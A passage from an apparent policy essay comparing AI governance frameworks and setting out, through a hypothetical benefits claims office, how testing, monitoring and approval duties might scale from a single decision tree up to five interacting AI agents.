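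Singapore's framework deals with complexity most directly. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. IMDA separates factors that make a failure worse, such as access to sensitive data, from factors that make one more likely. Since May 2026, the factors that make failure more likely have included system complexity, for example when several agents make decisions together or hand work to each other without a fixed order. The framework is voluntary and focuses on agents built on generative AI.

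| Rules | What they cover | How complexity matters | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses of AI, whatever the type of model | Indirectly, through autonomy and the work of understanding the system | Yes, from December 2027 for benefits |
| US model risk guidance | Statistical models, but not generative or agentic AI | Banks adjust their checks to their own models and risks | No |
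| OCC framework for examiners | Mainly generative and agentic AI | One consideration, after consequences and oversight | No |
| Singapore's framework | Agents built on generative AI | A listed factor that makes failure more likely | No |

### Should the rules depend on complexity?

The OCC's example is a good reason not to base a rule's strictness on a system's complexity. A decision tree of depth 5 that sends refusals automatically can do more harm than a language model that drafts letters for an official to rewrite. If regulators exempted simple systems, they would remove the duty to check the systems that are easiest to check.

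But complexity should affect what counts as evidence. The claims office has the same limit of 20 wrongful refusals a year whichever system it uses. It can check a handwritten tree mostly by comparing it with the law, but it has to run thousands of trials for a language model, and joint tests as well for five agents. A rule that only requires "appropriate testing" might let the office approve five agents after testing each of them alone, and those separate tests would miss the payslip loop.

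Regulators could ask two factual questions about a system instead of giving it a general complexity score. Complexity is hard to define, so companies could argue about the definition or describe their agents as a workflow. The first question is whether a person can list every rule the system will follow. If not, the system would need tests or proofs. The second is whether one agent's output can change what another agent does. If so, the whole group of agents would need to be tested together. Companies could still dispute borderline cases, but an inspector could settle many of them by reading the design and the logs.

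Another objection is that heavier demands on complex systems would discourage organisations from using the most accurate ones. This is a real drawback where a complex system clearly performs better, as it probably does at reading letters. Rudin's reporting rule would help, because an organisation could justify the extra complexity by publishing how the system compares with a simpler one. The claims office would have a strong case for using a language model to read letters but a weak one for using it to apply the savings limit.

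### Approving each version of the claims office

Perrow thought that society should abandon a technology if its accidents could be catastrophic and alternatives were affordable. The claims office's failures are smaller, but it is still useful to consider whether the office has an affordable alternative. It can decide against deploying five agents and still automate its work with a decision tree and a form.

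Approval becomes harder to assign as the system grows. An official who knows the law can approve a decision tree. When a system has several agents, different managers may each approve one while nobody approves the combination. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable person to answer for each agent and for the process it carries out. For the claims office, that means one named person who can stop all five agents and has read their instructions side by side. The approval should lapse when the office changes a model, adds a connection or starts dealing with outside agents.

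In the table, each version also needs any checks from the rows above that still apply to its parts.

| Version | What the office can prove | What it must test | What it must watch | Who approves | When to refuse deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tree of depth 5 | Every rule agrees with the law | Whether the fields are accurate, and whether any question stands in for a protected trait | The number of claims at each leaf, and successful appeals | An official who knows the law | A rule conflicts with the law, or nobody will re-examine refusals |
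| 100 trees | Chosen properties, such as that a lower income never turns a grant into a refusal | Accuracy compared with a small tree, and wrongful refusals in each group of claimants | Changes in the claims and in the model's scores | The same official, with someone who can run a solver | A small tree does as well, or the solver finds a counterexample to a required property |
| A language model | Almost nothing about its decisions, but software can block refusals that lack an official's approval | About 30,000 varied claims, unless officials decide every refusal | A random sample of refusals, and any change of model | The head of the office, using results from independent testers | The supplier can change the model without notice, or the office can afford neither the test nor the officials |
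| One agent | Limits on what it can read, change and send | Whole claims, run repeatedly, with some tools out of order | Letters, payments and other actions that are hard to undo | The head of the office, with the owners of every register and account the agent can change | It can do serious harm before anyone can stop it |
| Five agents | Limits on each agent's permissions and on the time a claim can take | All five together, with faults inserted at every link | Messages, shared files, loops and copied shortcuts | One named person who answers for the whole system, with the consent of any outside organisation whose agents take part | One agent does as well, the logs are incomplete, or outsiders' agents can instruct the office's own |
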